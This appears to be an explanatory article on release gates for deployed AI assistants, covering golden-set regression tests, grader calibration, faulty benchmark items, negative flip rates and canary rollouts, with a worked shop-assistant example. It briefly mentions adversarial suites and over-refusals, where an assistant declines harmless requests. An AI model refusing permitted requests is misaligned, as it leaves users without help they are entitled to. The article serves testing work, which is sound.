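# Release gates for a deployed AI assistant: golden-set regression tests, adversarial suites, skill-scoped tests and canary rollouts

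## What a release gate for an AI assistant is

A release gate is a check that a change to a product must pass before it moves to the next stage of release. An AI assistant is a software product that uses a large language model, a program that generates text, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies use AI assistants in customer service, in programming tools and with internal documents, and they change these assistants often. A new model, a reworded instruction or an added feature can break something that worked the day before.

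Early gates test the changed assistant on stored inputs, and customers don't see the results. In later gates, a small share of real users get the changed assistant while engineers watch the measurements. Every gate checks for regressions, meaning losses of quality or safety compared with the version now in service. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) treats the gate as a decision checkpoint with the verdicts promote, hold and roll back. Promoting sends the change on, holding keeps it where it is while someone investigates, and rolling back returns traffic to the earlier version.

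### Where the practice comes from

Regression testing is much older than language models. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, say its purpose is to provide confidence that a change does not harm what the software already did. The simplest method is to keep all the tests and rerun them after each change. Yoo and Harman credit Leung and White with the first systematic treatment, which distinguished changes that leave the specification alone, so that the old tests still apply, from changes to the specification, which can make old tests wrong. Yoo and Harman also noted that software containing other companies' components is hard to retest because the customer cannot see inside them. A language model rented from a provider is such a component, and most of the assistant's behaviour comes from it.

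Tests before release never cover everything users do, so engineers also began to release changes to a few users first. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes sending a few users to the new version, watching the results, and sending more as confidence grows. The name comes from the caged canaries that warned miners of toxic gas. Facebook already showed new versions to its own employees first, and the online chat company IMVU had software that automatically undid a release when business figures fell by a statistically significant amount. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large services, justifies the method by noting that most of Google's incidents follow the release of new code or configuration settings.

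*The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests and monitoring checks for machine learning models in production. One requires an automated system to "either bless the model or veto it" before it serves real traffic. Others require a canary stage and a fast way to roll back to the previous model. For the veto, the paper recommends loose thresholds on a fixed data set, to catch slow decay over many versions, and tighter thresholds relative to the previous version, to catch sudden drops. In interviews with 36 Google teams, no item on the list was in use at more than 80% of them. Many teams ran canaries, usually because their release tools made it easy. One team without such tools had tried it once and found it so painful that they would never do it again.

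Breck and colleagues were thinking of systems such as ad-click prediction, where the user's click, or lack of one, often shows within seconds whether the prediction was right. An assistant rarely gets such a clear signal about its answers.

### Why ordinary software tests do not suffice

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the correct output. If the program returns anything else, it has a bug. Assistants don't fit this scheme, most obviously because their answers to the same input vary.

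A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mostly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user controls. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference changes which token is most likely, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. In the paper's experiment, sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different completions with standard serving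 software and only one with modified arithmetic.

So repeatable output is possible, but it is slower to generate. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version of the fix in SGLang, another serving program. A company that rents its model may not have this option. *Belief-State Engine* (September 2026) still lists the lack of identical outputs at temperature 0 as a limitation of commercial services.

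Repeatability would also solve less than it seems to, because customers rarely phrase a question exactly as the test does, and a stable answer to the test's phrasing is weak evidence of how the assistant will answer other phrasings. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent prompts repeatedly to two small, older models. For gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs. When Nicholson made small changes to the prompts' wording, such as swapping in synonyms, the figure rose to 57%. The measure counts any difference in wording, so many of those answers may have meant the same thing.

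A release gate also has to define what counts as correct. A shop's assistant can explain a returns policy in hundreds of acceptable ways, and comparing its answers with one stored text would reject nearly all of them. Breck and colleagues had already warned against "golden tests" that compare a new model's results with a stored file, because teams end up updating the file blindly and a failure gives little insight into its cause. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) looks for breaches, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data, instead of aiming for identical text.

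A trial is one run of the assistant on one test case. A grader is the code, language model or person that checks the answer for a breach and decides whether the trial passed. Even a careful grader can fail a good answer that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

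An assistant can also change when nobody at the company has touched it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) notes that OpenAI had already updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice, with nothing visible to the developers who depended on it. A gate that runs only when a programmer submits new code would not have run for those updates. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore recommends running the tests at least daily as well as at each release.

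*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single failed test does not establish a fault, since a version that is better overall can still get wrong some cases that its predecessor got right. The gate therefore has to base its verdict on many trials, and it can still pass a harmful change (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm).

The old rule that any failed test blocks the release produces many false alarms. Suppose there are 400 cases, and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 400 pass in a single run is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the gate would block an unchanged assistant about 98 times out of 100. Google warns that operators learn to ignore or switch off a check that is too noisy. Looser limits reduce false alarms but let more bad changes through.

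### What can change, and why to change one thing at a time

The configuration is everything that determines the assistant's behaviour. The model is the largest part of it. The system prompt is the instructions that the company puts before every conversation. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the assistant loads for one kind of task. Tools are programs it can call, for instance to look up an order, and retrieval is the search that fetches documents for it to read. The configuration also includes the serving software and sampling settings such as temperature. Muse and colleagues include the filters that check inputs and outputs.

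The current version is the configuration now serving users, and the candidate version is the changed configuration that would replace it. Some candidates don't look like software releases. For example, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* calls for rerunning the tests after a major update to the documents that the assistant searches, which may belong to people outside the engineering team.

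Badagi and colleagues distinguish three situations for the model and the prompts. In one, a team adopts a new model and keeps its prompts. This is riskier than it seems, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Ma and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the same four prompts for spotting toxic comments and treated each pair of models as a possible update. In 55% of the updates, some prompts gained accuracy and others lost it. Between two snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on 1,000 online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the same instruction came with two worked examples. Those models are long obsolete and the size of the swings may not carry over, but developers could not have judged that update by testing a single prompt.

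A team may instead edit the prompt and keep the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) tested general-purpose prompt additions on strict machine-readable output, answers with citations from retrieved documents, and instruction following. The additions improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, so an edit aimed at one kind of answer needs tests on the others.

A team may also change the model and the prompt together, which Badagi and colleagues consider the riskiest case. Teams do this because a new model often needs a different prompt. The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had recently shrunk by 80%, and that adding examples to a prompt was no longer best practice for the newest models.

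Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompts first and introducing the new prompts once that result is stable. Suppose the current version passes 380 of 400 cases and the candidate, with a new model and a new prompt, passes 364. A team can't tell which change to undo from those two scores alone. If the new model with the old prompt passes about 380, the new prompt is the likely cause of the drop; if it passes about 364, the new model is. But the model and prompt can interact. A prompt full of workarounds for the old model may make a good new model look bad, and blocking the upgrade on that evidence would be a false alarm. The intermediate run is therefore best used for diagnosis, and the model and prompt that will serve users need a separate evaluation together.

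### The usual order of gates

The order runs from quick tests that involve no users to slow tests that involve real ones. The first test uses the golden set, a fixed, versioned collection of inputs with agreed standards for an acceptable answer. The candidate answers them all, graders mark the answers, and the gate compares the results with the current version's. Skill-scoped tests each check one skill, with a pass or fail for whether the assistant invokes it when it should and whether the skill then does its job. The adversarial suite contains inputs written to make the assistant break its rules. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work (or of targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts), must stay under a limit. Testers also need to count over-refusals, meaning harmless requests that the assistant declines, since an assistant that refused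 everything would have a perfect attack score. In a shadow run, the candidate answers copies of live requests, and the team compares its logged answers with what the current version told the customer and decides whether the differences are acceptable. The canary rollout serves the candidate to a small share of real traffic. The result is a decision to widen the share, wait or roll back, based on measurements such as errors and complaints. Full release happens when the share reaches 100%.

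Many teams use fewer steps. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends running a stored test suite, then sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if the metrics drop. That is slow compared with ordinary software, for which *Canary Release* gives minutes or hours as the expected length of a canary. An assistant needs longer because users may take a day to complain about a misleading answer, whereas a server crash is visible at once.

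*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the early gates respond to faults. It planted errors in the prompts of a system that handles support tickets and ran 60 tickets from each of two collections. Removing key safety constraints cut the share of tickets that met the policy by 97 percentage points in one collection and 93 in the other, and the gate blocked the release both times. The gate also blocked a subtler change that skewed how the system routed tickets, though that share fell by only 8 points and 2 points. A person reading five answers would have noticed the first fault. The 2-point drop is harder to interpret because it amounts to about one ticket in 60, and a gate that strict would probably block many harmless changes too.

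### An example: the shop assistant

An invented online shop will serve to work through the gates. Its support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and has five skills: order tracking, delivery changes, returns, refunds and product advice. The golden set has 400 cases. Customers have complained that the answers are too long to read on a phone, so the candidate adds two lines to the system prompt:

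> Keep answers short.
> Leave out details the customer did not ask for.

The prompt is the only part of the configuration that changes, so if the candidate does worse by more than chance can explain, the cause is easy to identify.

It is less obvious whether the candidate does worse. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a jacket. The current version replies that returns are free within 30 days and that sale items are excluded. The candidate leaves out the exclusion, so its answer is shorter, as the shop wanted, but wrong for a customer with a sale jacket. The change also alters the specification in Leung and White's sense, so some of the 400 cases may require details that the shop no longer wants, and someone will have to decide which omissions are improvements. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real case from April 2026, in which a limit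 on answer length passed weeks of internal testing before a broader test showed a 3% drop.

Suppose the candidate leaves out something important in one in 200 conversations. After full release, that would affect 500 customers a day. In a canary with 1% of traffic, it would affect about five of 1,000 conversations a day, and somebody would have to notice those five. The golden set would contain about two such cases if it mirrored the shop's traffic, and perhaps none if the people who wrote it had never thought of sale items.

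## Building and grading a golden set

The shop's golden set can catch the missing sale exclusion only if it contains a question about a sale item and a grading standard that the shorter answer fails. Someone must have written both before the prompt changed.

### Where the cases come from

Most teams already have a rough golden set in the questions their developers type in by hand before each release. Anthropic advises writing those down first, then drawing cases from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. A complaint is nearly a complete test case because it contains the question, the bad answer and often the reason it was bad.

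But customers only complain about failures they notice. In *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025) sort the errors of Adobe's assistant for marketing staff into three levels of severity, the worst being answers that look right but are wrong. To find those, people have to check real conversations. Adobe first tried to label nearly every question, but gave up when users were asking thousands a month.

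The simplest alternative is a random sample, in which the share of errors estimates the share in all traffic. Maharaj and colleagues compared this with a coreset, a small subset chosen to resemble the whole. Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then picks a fixed number of conversations and weights them so that the weighted sum of their embeddings is as close as possible to the sum for all conversations. If the severity of errors is roughly a linear function of the embedding, the error rates in the coreset will be close to the true ones. A coreset of 100 conversations estimated the rates as accurately as 125 random ones, and a coreset of 450 as accurately as 640. Adobe also says that coresets pick up rare problems that a random sample might miss, but the experiment measured only the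 overall proportions.

Any sample that mirrors traffic will contain few examples of rare problems. If one conversation in 200 concerns a sale return, a random sample of 400 has a 13% chance of containing none. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting money laundering, includes every illicit transfer but only a sample of the legal ones, because sampling at the true proportions would have left about four illicit transfers among 3,753.

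The shop could likewise use 40 of its 400 cases for sale returns. The set's unweighted pass rate would then no longer reflect the shop's traffic, since a candidate that failed all 40 would lose 10 percentage points while harming 0.5% of customers. To estimate the effect on traffic, the shop can weight each case by its group's share of traffic divided by the group's share of the set. For sale returns, that weight is 0.5% / 10% = 0.05.

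Test sets that people write from imagination can differ greatly from what users ask. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, measured this gap at Microsoft, where privacy rules stop engineers from reading most requests. A language model inside the protected system labels each request by purpose, tone, expected length and so on, and only the labels leave the system. They compared the mix of labels in a test set with the mix in a week of traffic, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffle. For requests to create Excel files, the old hand-written set scored 0.284, and a synthetic set generated from the traffic's labels scored 0.917.

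The second figure is unsurprising, because the researchers built the set to match those labels. The difference in accuracy matters more. On a five-point scale, the assistant averaged 4.29 on the hand-written set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Some of that gap may come from the synthetic wording, but the gap also suggests that the hand-written set had too few of the requests the assistant handled badly. A gate can't detect a regression on requests that are missing from its test set.

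### Writing a case

Anthropic's test of a good case is whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an answer. "Can I return a jacket?" fails this test. One of the shop's experts might reject an answer that leaves out the sale exclusion, while another accepts it because the customer never mentioned a sale. Any grader would inherit the confusion. The remedy is to put the sale into the question:

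| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Can I return the jacket I bought in last week's sale? |
| The answer must | State that the shop does not take back sale items |
| The answer must not | Promise a refund or offer a returns label |
| Reference answer | Sorry, we don't accept returns of sale items. |

The middle rows don't require specific wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends required facts of this kind, which experts write themselves or take from authoritative documents. Anthropic recommends running the reference answer through the graders, because if a known good answer fails, the test case is at fault. The instructions must also mention everything the graders check. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the graders looked for it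 in one particular place.

The set also needs cases where a behaviour should not occur. If every question about returns concerned a sale item, an assistant that refused all returns would get full marks. The shop also needs a case with a full-price jacket, where the answer must accept the return. To test web search in its own assistant, Anthropic needed both questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompt and the tests.

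Building and grading a golden set takes experts' time, which is often the bottleneck. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests planning each review session so that it yields several cases and reference answers the team can keep.

### How many cases to start with

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases from real failures. It argues that a small set can show the large effects that early changes to an assistant tend to have, and that teams who wait for hundreds of cases put off testing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, but warns that sets of this size can't estimate reliability in production.

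Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, recommends testing 10 to 30 inputs with code checks and about 30 core scenarios with a model as grader before every merge of new code, and about 1,000 cases before a major deployment. Of the 30 core scenarios in its example, 8 are ordinary requests, 16 are awkward ones with typos or missing context, and 6 are hostile. In the shop's set of 400, each case is worth a quarter of a percentage point. A later section covers the statistics of how small a loss a given number of cases can reveal.

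### Code, model and human graders

Code is the cheapest grader and gives the same result every time. It works best on facts that a program can look up. After a refund request, for example, code can check whether the refund exists in the shop's database, whatever the assistant told the customer. Code is a poor way to check wording. A check that the jacket answer contains the word "sale" would pass "Yes, you can return sale items" and fail "Sorry, we don't take back discounted clothing." Anthropic also warns against checking that the assistant took particular steps in a particular order, because an assistant that takes another valid route would fail.

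A language model can judge both of those jacket answers correctly if it has a rubric, which is a set of instructions describing what to look for. However, its verdicts can vary between runs, it costs more than grading with code, and a vague rubric makes it inconsistent. Anthropic suggests grading each quality, such as accuracy or tone, in a separate call, and allowing the model to answer "Unknown" so it doesn't invent a verdict.

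Teams judge the other two against people, but people are slow and they disagree. Maharaj and colleagues found that even their severity levels caused arguments, because whether an answer "looks wrong" depends on how much the user knows. They replaced the single judgement with a series of narrower questions, and a decision tree derives the severity from the answers. Experts step in only where the annotators disagree.

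Calibrating a model grader means comparing its verdicts with people's on the same answers. Two people label each answer separately and settle their differences. The model then grades the same answers, and the team reads the disagreements, rewrites the rubric and tries again, preferably on new answers. Plain agreement can mislead here. If people pass 95 of 100 answers, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time and catches no bad answers at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

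κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes an answer. For the grader that passes everything, both are 0.95, so κ is 0.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for business researchers who label texts with language models, recommends 100 human-labelled items by default, spread across the possible labels and including borderline cases. For simple labels, it says 30 to 50 are enough to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa. That seems optimistic, because with 50 answers split evenly between pass and fail, one changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.04.

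### Replacing the grading model

Calibration holds only for the model the team calibrated. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading prompts fixed and changed only the model. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, on two public collections with human grades. One prompt, UMBRELA, leads the model through some steps and asks for a grade. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and derives the grade from those ratings. The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones in the 2019 collection.

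| Grading model | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |

So the same upgrade, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, lowered the score by 20 points under one prompt and raised it by 6 under the other. Across both collections, the older model was right and the newer one wrong on 28.0% of passages under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM. The 28.0% must be a share of all grades. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that would be too small to produce a 20-point fall. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. From Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, the equivalent figure under UMBRELA was only 2.3%. Random variation probably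 doesn't explain these differences, at least for the Gemini models, whose agreement hardly changed when the researchers repeated the runs.

Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models to find out why grades went wrong. Under UMBRELA, the newer model's most common fault was fixing on a single keyword or detail. Under EXAM, it was judging relevance too strictly, and in 18% of the lost grades the final number contradicted the model's own reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand.

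Grading search results on a four-point scale is harder than passing or failing a shop's answers, so the shop's losses may be smaller, but the risk for a release gate is the same. Suppose the current version's stored score is 95%, the shop then upgrades its grader, and the candidate gets 91%. The drop may be due entirely to the new grader. The shop should regrade the current version's stored answers with the new grader before comparing the two versions, and check the new grader against people, as Yu and colleagues recommend for every model update. A rented grader can also change without notice, which is a reason to rerun the human-labelled set on a schedule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises deciding in advance how much drift is acceptable.

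### Broken cases

Even well-known test sets contain many faulty cases. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. The software change may account for some of the 53-point gain.

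Anthropic also reports a grading fault that rewarded models for ignoring the target they were given. The instructions in some tasks by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions failed.

Expert review doesn't catch every faulty test item. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already reviewed once. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, and in 35.5% the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. These were the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate in the whole set would be lower.

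OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The tasks the filter let through did not get the same scrutiny, so more of them may be broken.

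The four kinds of fault would cause different errors in a release gate. Tests that are too strict, prompts that leave out a requirement, and misleading prompts all tend to make good answers fail. This causes a false alarm if the current version happens to phrase things as the grader expects and the candidate doesn't. Tests that check too little cause misses by passing bad answers. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%. A team that leaves the audit to agents may therefore overlook the cases that let regressions through.

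Anthropic treats a test case as probably broken if a strong model never passes it in many trials, and advises reading the full record of failed trials to see whether the failures were fair. Reading failures won't expose a test that checks too little, because such a test lets bad answers pass, so somebody also has to read a sample of passing answers.

### How hard cases and incidents become regression cases

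Some cases go into a set because the assistant can't yet handle them. Suppose the shop's assistant often fails when a customer wants to return two items from different orders. The case is useful to developers, but it makes a poor gate, since a failure is weak evidence that the latest change broke anything. Anthropic describes moving such cases to the regression suite once the assistant passes them reliably. The regression suite should have a pass rate close to 100%, so that any decline is a sign that something broke.

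A few passes in a row don't show that the assistant handles a case reliably, because they could be luck. An assistant that gets a case right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three trials in a row and an 11% chance of passing ten. If the team admits cases after three passes, some will fail later even though nothing has changed, and the gate will count those failures as regressions in whichever candidate comes next.

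Incidents can go into the regression suite as soon as the team has fixed them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a frozen suite of core tasks and earlier failures, and turns successful attacks into repeatable cases. For the shop, each incident should produce at least two cases, one with the original question and one where the opposite answer is right. Otherwise the easiest way to fix the sale-jacket mistake is to mention the exclusion to everyone, which is the kind of padding the shop wanted to cut.

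### How a golden set ages

A golden set can go out of date when the data its questions refer to changes. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions about a company's workspace, reused 20 questions from earlier rounds. Half of them referred to things that were no longer in the workspace, such as tasks from an old project. For some of these, the right response was now to say that the information wasn't there, which a grader using the old answer key would have marked wrong. The evaluation kept the old questions for diagnosis and relied mainly on 80 new ones.

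Cases also leak. Public test sets get into training data, and OpenAI lists this contamination among its reasons for giving up SWE-bench Verified. A private set can leak when a developer pastes a failed case into the system prompt as a worked example. The assistant then passes that case by copying the answer, but may still fail the next customer with the same problem.

Developers can spoil a set without copying anything. Google warns that if a team edits its prompt every day to pass the nightly tests, the prompt will end up suited to those tests. It recommends a "final exam" for each release candidate, with 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large pool that the team hasn't seen. But Google also suggests having a language model write the pool, which may then have the same fault as Microsoft's hand-written set unless the team matches the inputs to its traffic.

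Each quarter, Adobe labels a new sample of real traffic and divides it into a development set, which every team may use, and a smaller holdout set, reserved for the final evaluation before launch. Adobe requires a change to do at least as well as the production version on the holdout set. This split protects against tuning to the test examples as long as developers don't study the holdout failures and fix them one by one, because that would make the holdout a second development set.

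Scores from before and after a refresh aren't comparable. Suppose the shop's current version scores 95% on the old set and 91% on the new one because the new questions are harder. A candidate that scores 92% on the new set is slightly ahead of the current version, but anyone who compares it with last quarter's report will see a three-point drop. The shop therefore has to run the current version on the new set before it judges any candidate. Adobe reduces this problem by merging each new sample into the previous quarter's sets and then leaving the sets unchanged for three months.

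Refreshes also take labour. New features can change the right answer, so old labels go out of date too. Maharaj and colleagues save some work by reusing the labels experts produce during a feature's final evaluation, which can become the new reference labels for the holdout set. The development set may need a larger round of labelling.

### Whether the set covers enough

Teams have no accepted way to measure whether a golden set is complete. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that practitioners rely on project-specific judgement, for example by grouping similar user questions and testing some from each group, or by asking experts for unusual cases. The paper proposes measuring coverage of the ways an assistant uses its tools, the kinds of input it receives and the sequences of steps it takes, but leaves the formal definition open.

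Ordinary software has older measures, such as line coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied such measures to the software around the model in ten popular open-source agents. In the code that handles the model's output, the existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the small faults planted for the study. These measures reveal untested code, but line coverage doesn't apply to a system prompt because a prompt isn't executed line by line.

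Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, propose scoring tests by the share of a prompt's requirements they cover instead. Their method splits the prompt into single requirements and uses a language model to judge whether a given test follows from them. It then increases the model's attention to one requirement. If that makes the model more confident that the test follows, the requirement counts as covered. On two sets of programming tasks, tests written to raise this score found 49% and 57% of the faults, against 18% and 24% for tests written to run more code. One reason is that a generated program may leave out a feature entirely, and measuring how much code the tests run can't reveal that a test for that feature is missing.

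The experiments covered only short Python tasks, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which isn't available for rented models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also recounts an older doubt about coverage scores, which is that for tests written by people, the link between coverage and real bugs found can largely vanish once researchers control for the number of tests. It found little sign of this for tests written by language models, and Tambon and colleagues report that their effect doesn't depend on the number of tests either. Nobody has yet shown the same for a golden set of customer questions.

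A team can also pad its golden set to twice the size by rephrasing every question. *RACC* (2026) proposes a coverage measure for safety tests, based on the principle that coverage should rise when a set gains new successful attacks but not when it gains rephrased or harmless prompts.

The shop can do a crude version of all this by hand. It can list the rules in its system prompt and returns policy and count the cases that test each one. It can also delete one rule at a time from the prompt and check whether the golden set detects the change, much as *LLM Readiness Harness* did with its planted errors. If the shop removes the sale exclusion and the score stays at 95%, the golden set needs another case to cover that rule.

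## How a higher average score can hide new failures

Even a golden set with the right cases can mislead a gate that looks only at the total. Suppose the shop's current version passes 380 of the 400 cases and the candidate with the shorter answers passes 384. The score has risen from 95% to 96%, so a gate that compares only the scores would promote the candidate. Comparing the two versions case by case gives more detail:

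| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 368 | 12 | 380 |
| Current version fails | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 384 | 16 | 400 |

The 12 cases that the current version passes and the candidate fails are negative flips, and the 16 that went the other way are positive flips. The change in score depends only on the difference between the two counts, so four positive flips and no negative ones would also have raised the score by one point. The two scores are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 16 negative flips, because the candidate fails only 16 cases in total.

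### Two definitions of the negative flip rate

Some researchers divide the negative flips by all the cases, which gives the shop 12/400, or 3.0%. Others divide by the cases the old version passed, which gives 12/380, or 3.2%.

The negative flip rate over all cases is easy to compare with the change in score, because that change equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. The negative flip rate over previously passed cases estimates the chance that something that worked before the update now fails, which is closer to what a returning customer experiences.

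The two rates are almost equal when the current version passes most cases, but they diverge when it passes few. If it had passed only 100 of the 400 cases and the candidate had broken 12 of those, the rates would be 3% of all cases and 12% of previously passed cases. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition.

### From image classifiers to language models

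Before today's assistants existed, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined negative flips for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Its example is a photo manager whose new version makes mistakes on old photos that the previous version got right. Each new mistake feels like a step backward, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes in total.

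Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. Updating from AlexNet, an early network, to a far more accurate one still introduced errors on about 3%.

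They also proposed a relative rate, which compares the flips with the number expected if the new version's errors fell at random:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old pass rate × new failure rate)

For the shop, the relative rate is 3.0% / (95% × 4%), or 79%. The candidate's failures are therefore mostly unrelated to the current version's, which suggests that the new prompt causes failures of its own. When Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network, the relative rate was about 30%, so the two copies shared many of their mistakes.

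Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in text classifiers built on Google's language model BERT. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.82% of about 40,000 test cases. Changing only the random seed broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases on four tasks.

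In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to models that generate text. They adapted Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 to a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong. On a summarisation task, where an answer can be slightly better or worse, the average score rose a little after the update, but 49% of the summaries scored lower.

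Echterhoff and colleagues also counted cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. All these models are obsolete, but the flip rate is still in use. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses it to limit how many correct answers a model loses when it is allowed to decline to answer.

### How often model updates break answers

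In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured flips in six updates of small, openly available models on six public benchmarks. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. The table gives the ranges for the other five updates, with losses as a share of the answers the old model got right.

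| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K, school maths | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH, harder maths | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP, programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

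Qwen3, for example, gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 MMLU-Pro questions that its predecessor, Qwen2.5, had answered correctly. It correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, so accuracy on the 3,000 questions rose by 2.1 points.

The highest rates probably overstate the danger to a product. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a lucky guess is likely to become a wrong answer even if the new model is just as capable. Sheng and Lu also ran each question only once per model, so some of these changes may be noise, which the next section covers. A mature golden set looks more like GSM8K in the Qwen2.5 update, where the old model answered 1,196 questions correctly (about 91%) and the new one got 31 of those (2.6%) wrong.

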